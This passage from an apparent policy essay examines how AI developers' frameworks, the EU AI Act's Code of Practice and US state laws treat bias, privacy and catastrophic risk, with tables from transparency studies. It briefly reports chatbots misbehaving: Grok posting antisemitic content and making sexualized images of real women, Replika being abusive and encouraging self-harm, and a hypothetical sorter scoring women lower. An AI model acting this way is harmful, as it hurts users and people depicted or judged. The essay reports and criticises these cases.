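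The rules also exempt internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the recommendation. A recruiter who has Claude summarize each résumé and then makes her own choice might not have to tell applicants that she used it. If the summaries understate women's achievements, her choice could be as biased as the sorter's.

A larger limitation is that Anthropic wrote these rules for its customers. If Claude scored women lower without a staffing agency's knowledge, the agency might be breaking the ban on discriminatory practices, and Anthropic could warn it, limit its access or cut it off, but Anthropic itself would not have broken any rule in the document. Anthropic invites people to report biased output by email or with a feedback button, but it doesn't promise to correct the model by a certain date or to pay anyone who lost a job as a result.

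This leaves much of the work to deployers, and their readiness varies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders, conducted with McKinsey, in which the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. But their average maturity was 2.3 on a four-level scale, and a company at level 2 is still building the practices into its work. When asked about obstacles, 59% mentioned gaps in knowledge and 48% mentioned budgets. Some of these companies would probably struggle to provide the qualified reviewer that Anthropic requires.

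### Rules for models and for the people who build them

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic says Claude's constitution describes the values, knowledge and behavior it wants the model to have. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asks models to treat people fairly and protect their privacy. These documents address the missing characteristics more directly than a usage policy does, because they concern what the model does when the customer has done nothing wrong.

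But the two documents describe an aim, and a developer can train a model to treat applicants alike and still release one that doesn't. Neither document states how large a difference in scores the company would accept.

Microsoft comes closer with the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, which sets requirements for its own product teams. If a system may work worse for some demographic groups, the team has to set a target for the largest acceptable difference in performance and evaluate the system against it. This shows that a large developer can write a measurable limit on unfairness. However, the team sets the target itself, and outsiders generally can't see what it chose or whether the product met it.

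Anthropic researches bias as well as writing rules about it. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic says that it studies discriminatory output and political evenhandedness. Outside experts help it test how easily people can get around the Usage Policy. The company is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The certification shows that Anthropic has a proper system for managing risks, but not that Claude is fair.

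On privacy, Anthropic lets users export their data and opt out of having it used for training. These rights are useful to its customers but do less for people who appear in someone else's conversation. For example, an employee whose manager pastes her medical note into a chatbot has no account in which to change the settings.

### The same questions for both sets of rules

The table applies the four questions to Anthropic, which has made the clearest claim that its other policies fill the gap.

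| Question | Usage Policy and societal research | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable limit on the model? | No | Partly |
| Who is responsible? | A team that enforces the rules for users | A named office, the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Do outsiders check? | Experts test some topics, and a certifier has checked the management system | Experts review some Risk Reports, and a third party checks procedures about once a year |
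| Can it delay a release? | No stated commitment | Yes, in two situations |

The frontier framework does better on every question, though by less than one might expect. Its most precise threshold, for automated research, is a doubling in the pace of AI progress or a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Its other thresholds rely on words such as "significantly".

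The commitment to delay, which concerns models that cross the threshold for automated research, is also conditional. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases, it promises only to seriously consider a pause.

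Still, an Anthropic employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can cite a written standard and use the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of it. A colleague who thinks the model is biased can say so in what Anthropic describes as a general forum for concerns, but would have trouble naming a commitment the company had broken.

Anthropic can add formal rules when it has a reason to. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law and other regulations. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic still treats discrimination as a subject for research rather than formal rules.

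OpenAI's documents differ in much the same way. Its Preparedness Framework led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it improved protections against cyberattacks, but its Model Spec has no threshold that would have held Astra back if it had scored women's résumés lower than men's. Microsoft may be the exception, since its standard for product teams is more specific about fairness than many frontier frameworks are about catastrophic risks.

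### Policies are easier to find than test results

A company could manage bias well without publishing a formal commitment, so what developers report about their practice also matters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

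The table shows the share of indicators that five companies met in four areas, with the average for all 13.

| Company | Usage policy | Rules for model behavior | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 75% | 60% | 71% |
| Google | 80% | 75% | 20% | 43% |
| Meta | 40% | 75% | 20% | 29% |
| xAI | 60% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 69% | 67% | 32% | 43% |

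Companies are much more open about their rules than about the risks those rules address. All 13 publish a list of prohibited uses, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason is commercial, since good results on capability tests help sell a model, while a published list of its risks may help someone sue the company.

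xAI's scores are the most striking. It disclosed more about its usage policy than Meta did, but met none of the indicators on risk or on monitoring after release. The index measures disclosure, so xAI may have done work it didn't publish. IBM met every indicator on risks, which at least shows that publishing this information is possible, though IBM's models are less advanced and may give it less to hide.

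The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two numbers are not really comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different group of companies, and fewer of them cooperated. Part of the decline is real, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published, but the totals don't show how much.

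### How often do developers report tests for bias and privacy?

The transparency index measures whether companies report on risks in general. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluations of seven specific kinds of social impact, including bias and privacy. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outside researchers. They scored each report from zero to three on each kind of impact. Zero meant no evaluation, one a vague mention, two a concrete result with little explanation, and three enough detail to understand the test.

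In this study, bias includes stereotypes and harmful associations. "Disparate performance" means that a model works less well for some groups, for example by misunderstanding speakers of a minority dialect. Privacy covers risks such as a model repeating personal data from its training. These are the average scores for the reports of four large developers.

| Company | Bias | Disparate performance | Privacy |
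|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Anthropic has a long list of privacy rules for its customers and received the maximum score for disclosing its usage policy, but it reported almost nothing about whether its own models leak personal information. Google scored highest in all three columns even though its frontier framework has no commitment on fairness or privacy, so a framework's omissions are a poor guide to what a company tests.

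Across all the developers' reports, the average level of detail was 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each kind of impact, so nearly every study contained one. They counted developers' reports even when the reports contained no such evaluations.

Outside researchers still do a lot of useful work here, particularly on bias, but usually after release, when thousands of businesses may already be using the model. They also can't measure everything, because only the developer knows exactly what data it used and how it trained the model.

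Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined. The average score was about 0.9 for models released in the first half of 2024 and about 0.4 over the next four quarters. It then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest in more than two years. That quarter included only 11 models, so the rise could be an anomaly, but it still makes a steady decline hard to support. Comparisons within individual companies are stronger evidence of a decline. Meta reported detailed bias tests for its early Llama models and only vague ones for its most recent release in the study, and the researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

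They also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said that bias gets reasonable attention but is "not a priority right now", and that the company plays it down because of the political climate. The interviewee added that social evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but it would explain why companies work much harder on sensitive content such as hate speech, which can quickly embarrass them, than on small differences in how a model treats men and women.

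Stanford HAI checked whether developers use shared tests, which let outsiders compare models. It looked for published results for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of safety or responsible AI. Of 63 possible results in each group, developers had reported 36 for general ability and five for safety or responsible AI. Only Anthropic reported more than two of those five, for Claude Opus 4.5.

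This is weaker evidence about fairness than it seems. Only one of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks, BBQ, tests for bias. Others test whether a model resists harmful requests or has knowledge useful for cyberattacks and weapons, so developers also left out shared tests of catastrophic risks. Stanford HAI also notes that companies run many internal tests that don't appear in such a comparison.

If each developer uses a private test, a customer choosing a model to sort résumés can't compare two developers' results, and a regulator can't tell whether a new model is fairer than the old one, even if the tests are excellent. Private tests also cause problems for catastrophic risks, but for those a company at least has to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold.

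### When a written rule doesn't prevent harm

The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. More people were using AI, and the database depends heavily on English-language news, so the increase doesn't prove that policies are getting worse, and individual cases are more informative.

xAI's chatbot Grok is a clear example. In July 2025, after an update that loosened its filters, Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. Stanford HAI recounts that xAI removed the posts, temporarily stopped the chatbot's text replies and acknowledged that the incident was serious. Early in 2026, users had Grok make sexualized images of real people, often from ordinary photographs of women. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. (The EU has since banned AI apps for making such images.)

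Prohibiting users from making these images was the wrong way to address the problem, or at least not enough. The person who wanted the image had no reason to obey the rule, and the woman in the photograph had never agreed to any terms with xAI. The company could have controlled its model more easily than millions of users. A developer can give an image model 1,000 photographs, ask it to undress the people in them, count how often it complies, and withhold the model until that number is close to zero. This test gives results as measurable as those of most tests for dangerous abilities, and it probably costs much less.

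Harm can also build up in private conversations. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, an AI companion app. The chatbot was sometimes abusive itself, and sometimes it encouraged or helped users who were already doing something harmful, including self-harm. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks don't cover harms within such relationships.

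Courts may now have to decide what a developer owes people in this position. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for different age groups, and the states still have to prove their case. One person's death would not meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But if the states succeed, OpenAI's public assurances about everyday safety may bind it more than the framework does.

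### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence that a usage policy can bind a company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

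In February 2026, the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's refusal to remove the two restrictions from its acceptable-use policy. The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about that policy, although the immediate argument was about contract terms.

Anthropic lost the contract, and the government also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company and military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked these measures. She held that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it disliked the restrictions, but could not use other powers to punish the company for insisting on them. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia,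 2026) adds that she found illegal retaliation against the company's protected speech.

But on 25 September, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found "ample support" for the designation, with one dissenting. The D.C. Circuit doesn't hear appeals from Lin's court, so its decision did not itself overturn hers.

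Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic kept a rule about surveillance when doing so was very expensive, and few companies have given up as much over a capability threshold. This counts against the view that only frontier frameworks contain serious commitments.

But keeping the restriction was Anthropic's choice. If it had dropped the restriction to save the contract, the Usage Policy would have given the people under surveillance no right to object. Anthropic also reserves the power to write different terms for certain government customers when it judges that the contract and other safeguards are adequate. A government agency could therefore get permission for something an ordinary business may not do, and the public might not know what the company had allowed.

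The dispute was also about one customer's use of a model Anthropic had already released. A comparable commitment on fairness would require the company to withhold a new model from all customers, and lose those sales, if the model treated men and women differently. The Usage Policy contains no such commitment. Developers can also abandon even well-known restrictions. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

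## How have governments divided these risks?

Governments have mostly divided these risks the way the companies have. Their rules for developers of frontier models concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination, privacy and faulty products come under other laws, most of which apply to the businesses that sell or use AI products. Those laws cover many of the harms that frontier frameworks leave out. Since 2025, however, the EU has postponed its rules on hiring software until the end of 2027, and Colorado has repealed its law against discrimination by AI, which had not yet taken effect.

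### Three sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has separate rules for practices the EU considers unacceptable, high-risk uses of AI, and general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Who has most of the duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | Anyone who sells or uses the system | Stop |
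| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, some medical devices | The firm that sells the finished product, and the deployer | Manage risks, check data for bias, allow human oversight |
| General-purpose models | GPT-6 Astra | The developer | Document the model and, if it poses "systemic risk", assess and reduce that risk |

The EU's AI Act treats a résumé sorter as a high-risk use, no matter who trained the model inside it. The firm that sells the sorter must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, make the product accurate and secure, and design it so a person can oversee it. An employer that uses the sorter must tell applicants, and a rejected applicant can ask what part it played in the decision. Together with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, these duties touch on all seven of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI.

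However, the protection covers only listed uses, and rental housing isn't one of them. The tenant whose landlord's software turned her down would have to argue that it assessed her creditworthiness, which is a listed use. She might well succeed, because her score combined income, debts and rental history. A tenant whose score came only from past evictions would have a weaker case. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't stop a security service from using a model to read every citizen's messages.

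If the firm that sells the sorter built it on OpenAI's model, OpenAI must tell the firm what kinds of data it used and where they came from, but the firm can't search that data for bias. Whether OpenAI itself must check for bias depends largely on what counts as a systemic risk.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the models. Non-discrimination and privacy are fundamental rights in EU law, so discrimination and privacy violations seem to count among these effects.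 They may still fall outside the definition because they may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, since a less capable model can discriminate as easily as an advanced one.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns this definition into instructions. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code, consulting a working group of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it gives them a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act.

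The experts' first draft listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The other five were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, and large-scale manipulation.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had four entries. The experts had made automated research part of loss of control. They had moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. This second list also included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, so it wasn't limited to social harms.

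After the change, a signatory had to assess all four compulsory risks and define tiers for each, much like the capability thresholds in a frontier framework. It had to assess a risk from the other list only if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk. Tiers for those risks were optional.

The experts explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had moved these risks mainly because they thought other laws dealt with them better. Those laws include the GDPR, the EU's laws on digital platforms, and the AI Act's own chapters on finished AI systems. The experts still considered the risks serious. Companies defend their frameworks in a similar way, but they point to their own other policies instead of Parliament's statutes.

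Another reason was convenience. An explainer published with the draft said the aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that many companies already used. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), sixteen organizations and individual experts quoted the explainer critically and objected that all but one of the company frameworks it mentioned made no serious attempt to deal with human rights or child sexual abuse content, and that many, such as Meta's and Google's, left out bias. Their objection is a good one, since companies had decided for themselves to leave discrimination out and the EU risked adopting their choice because it was common.

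### The objections from lawmakers and civil society

On 25 March 2025, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025). The eight included Brando Benifei, who had led the work in the European Parliament; Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states; and current and former members of parliament from four political groups.

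Benifei and colleagues argued on legal grounds that the experts had confused how the Act decides which models pose systemic risk with how it decides which risks developers must assess. The Act classifies models by their capabilities, or alternatively by their size and reach. Once a model qualifies, they said, its developer must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights, without any further test of the model's capabilities. They cited recital 110, in the Act's explanatory introduction, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks.

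The recital is strong evidence of what the negotiators wanted. But recitals can't override a law's articles, and the letter does not address the awkward phrase in the definition itself, "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The lawmakers also exaggerated slightly when they called the assessments "entirely voluntary", because the draft required signatories to assess any other systemic risk that met its conditions. However, signatories decided whether a risk met those conditions, so the requirement would have been hard to enforce.

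The joint letter focused more on practical consequences. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks a developer had selected, and the developer could refuse to tell firms building on its model about any other risk. That would hurt the seller of the résumé sorter, which must check for bias and needs the developer's help to do so. The letter cited NIST's AI RMF among the frameworks that connect how developers train and adjust their models with risks to rights.

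*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) makes a similar argument. Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, and the other two belonged to the Code's working group. The paper points out that researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large training dataset, only because the dataset was open to inspection. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

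Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 took too little computing power to count automatically as a systemic-risk model, but the EU could still designate it as one because of how many people used it. If DeepSeek then signed the Code, it might not have to do anything about harmful bias in R1, because it would be required to assess only dangers that come from the model's abilities. This example supports the lawmakers' reading better than anything in their letter, because designating a model for its reach makes little sense if risks that depend on reach don't count.

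The Code was also unusual internationally. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report had recognized privacy as a systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also chaired one of the Code's working groups.

The critics suspected political pressure. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the Code talked about easing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI. Neither remark proves why the experts changed the list. The experts' stated reason was plausible in March 2025, because the Act's rules for hiring software were due to take effect in less than a year and a half.

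### What the final Code requires

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. The same four risks remained compulsory, but signatories must now also look for others in five areas, including fundamental rights.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory first lists the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and intimate images made without consent. It then decides which risks are systemic based on the nature of each. To qualify, a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

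Every signatory therefore has to consider discrimination, but it may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk. In the earlier example, biased hiring software deprives a disadvantaged group of 40,000 job offers. The harm clearly spreads at scale, and its impact is arguably significant. The developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, since companies were using biased hiring software years before ChatGPT. Someone at the same company could reply that employers trust a model with millions of applications only if it is very capable, so the scale of the harm depends on capability. Both arguments are reasonable, and the developer is the first to decide whether the risk is systemic.

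If a signatory decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must define what level of that risk it accepts, add a safety margin, and go ahead with the model only if the risk is within that level. For risks outside the compulsory four, it may use criteria other than capability tiers when tiers are unsuitable. It could therefore limit bias directly, for example with a maximum gap between men's and women's scores, and hold back a model that exceeded the limit. The Code thus already contains a procedure for delaying a biased model, though a signatory can avoid it by deciding that the risk isn't systemic.

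Bias may also matter indirectly, because the Code lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and poor explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer assessing the risk of manipulation, for instance, may need to consider whether its model exploits members of a particular religious group, which is very different from testing whether the model marks down their job applications.

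The four risk categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the Code makes compulsory. In a statement accompanying the final text, the experts who wrote this part of the Code urged the Commission to make clear that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They expected those duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

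Benifei welcomed the result, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he and other members of parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that removed provisions on public transparency and weakened those on risk assessment. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says the drafters "seesawed" on what counts as systemic risk.

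It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce the requirement to search for other risks. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models released before the duties began must comply by August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Later duties, and a new ban

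Since then, the EU has postponed many of the rules meant to cover discrimination. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out the new dates.

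The delay weakens the experts' main argument for removing discrimination from the compulsory list, which relied partly on the Act's rules for finished systems. Those rules were originally due to take effect on the same day that the Commission gained the power to enforce model developers' duties. The new timetable leaves 16 months in which developers need not treat bias as a systemic risk and companies selling résumé-sorting software need not check for it under the AI Act.

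Other laws still apply during those months. EU equality law forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use software. The GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The tenant could use that ruling against the firm that scored her. But these laws mostly help people who already know that software has harmed them, whereas the postponed duties would have required companies to look for the harm first.

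The EU moved in the opposite direction on fake sexual images. In March 2025, they were on the Code's list of risks for potential consideration. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make such images, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban was another part of the Digital Omnibus and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

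A ban suits this harm because an app for undressing people in photographs has no legitimate purpose worth protecting. Regulators don't need to decide how capable the app is or how much it adds to what older software could do. Bias in hiring software is harder to regulate because employers have good reasons to want help sorting thousands of applications. A law has to separate acceptable software from unacceptable software, which requires standards and testing.

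The EU has also made it easier to get compensation for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient given a dangerous dose because of a faulty prescription tool could claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But according to the directive's recitals, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove that an AI system had caused their loss.

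### Catastrophe in California and New York

California and New York have written narrower laws on frontier models than the EU has. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Law and term | Minimum harm | How the harm must come about |
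|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | Through a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control |
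| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, "critical harm" | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property | A weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |

OpenAI's legal framework takes its example of 50 deaths from California's definition, which is also why the company's definition of loss of control mentions murder, assault, extortion and theft. California's definition counts serious injuries too, so an attack that killed nobody but put 60 people in intensive care could qualify.

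Biased hiring software fails California's test because the $1.2 billion in lost wages doesn't come from a single incident and because discrimination isn't among the kinds of conduct the law lists. Even if a model rejected every woman who applied for a job in California on the same afternoon, it would not have helped to make a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. New York's original wording did not require a single incident, but it would also have excluded biased hiring software, because job discrimination is generally a civil wrong rather than a crime.

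California also wrote a form of marginal risk into its definition. The definition excludes danger from information a model provides if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't rule out a risk by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic's policy is less strict because it leaves room for that argument.

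California's SB 53 requires companies to do what they had previously only promised. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for its frontier models and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws strengthen frontier frameworks, but they also make the frameworks' existing scope more permanent, because a company can now cite a statute to explain what its framework covers. No equivalent statute requires a second framework for bias.

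### American laws on bias and privacy

In the United States, people harmed by biased software must rely mainly on laws much older than generative AI. Federal civil rights laws from the 1960s and 1970s forbid discrimination in employment, housing and lending. In employment, they cover both deliberate discrimination and practices with a "disparate impact", which disadvantage one group without a sufficient business reason. Discrimination by résumé-sorting software is most likely to be of this second type.

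Small differences can go undetected under these laws. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If software lowers women's chance of an offer from 5% to 4.5% and leaves men's at 5%, women are still selected at 90% of the men's rate, so the software passes this rough test no matter how many employers use it.

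Enforcement has weakened too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Individuals can still sue, but they have the most difficulty discovering this sort of bias.

One lawsuit may extend responsibility beyond employers. Derek Mobley, who says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join a nationwide claim of age discrimination. Workday denies that its software discriminates. If Mobley wins, companies that sell screening software will have a strong reason to test it, and they may demand evidence from the developers whose models they use.

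The tenant is better protected in the United States than the job applicant. If a landlord rejects her because of a report from a screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the landlord to tell her and to name the company. She can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. That would probably solve the problem if the report listed the eviction of someone else with the same name, but it would not help if the facts were all correct and the software weighed them unfairly.

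Some cities and states have added newer rules. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Some of the others may not have had to publish one, because the law covers only tools that heavily influence the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The law also sets no maximum level of bias, so an employer can publish an audit that shows severe bias and keep using the tool.

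Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, intended or not. A Texas law that took effect the same day forbids only AI built or used with intent to discriminate. A staffing agency whose AI sorter unintentionally marked down women could therefore violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

Privacy law is also uneven. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, but about 20 states have. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish fake sexual images of people without their consent and requires websites to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act gives victims no way to stop a developer from offering the app that makes the images, whereas the EU's ban applies to the app itself.

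### Colorado's law and the federal campaign against state rules

Colorado came closest to making developers responsible for discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to carry out annual impact assessments, and developers had to give them the documentation to do so. A developer selling AI for hiring in Colorado would have needed to know whether its product was biased.

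The law never took effect. xAI challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request, according to LawFuel. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, and mentions the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

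Colorado's new AI law no longer includes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It focuses on transparency and applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law gives consumers certain rights and requires companies to document their tools. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

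Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each of 500 rejected applicants counted as a separate violation, an employer that failed to give them the required notices could owe $10 million. But an employer that sent every notice on time could obey the law and still use biased software to sort applicants. The applicants would know about the software but would have to prove discrimination under older laws.

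The federal government wants to override state laws of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025, with an executive order that criticized Colorado's original law by name and claimed that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. The order also created a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed legislation. GLACIS (2026), a company that helps businesses comply with AI rules, pointed out in June that only Congress or a court can override a state law and that neither had done so.

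The objection in the order has some basis, since software that selects men and women at equal rates may have to ignore a real difference in qualifications. But Colorado had required reasonable care, not equal results. A developer that found its model scored women lower than equally qualified men, and corrected this, would have made the results more accurate.

### The revision of the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In August 2026, NIST still had version 1.0 on its website, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

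The effect on the seven characteristics depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. If NIST reads it narrowly, it would change only a few passages, such as a recommendation that organizations prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" could stay, because a bank can measure whether its software wrongly rejects Black customers without a diversity policy. If NIST reads the instruction broadly, it might remove that characteristic or reduce it to statistical error, since its current definition of fairness refers to "equality and equity".

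The administration is concerned about some kinds of bias. On the day it published the plan, Trump signed an order requiring that the language models federal agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A revised AI RMF might therefore give more attention to political bias and less to bias by race or sex. Reducing political bias would not necessarily protect a woman applying for a job, because a model can answer questions about abortion evenhandedly and still score her résumé below a man's.

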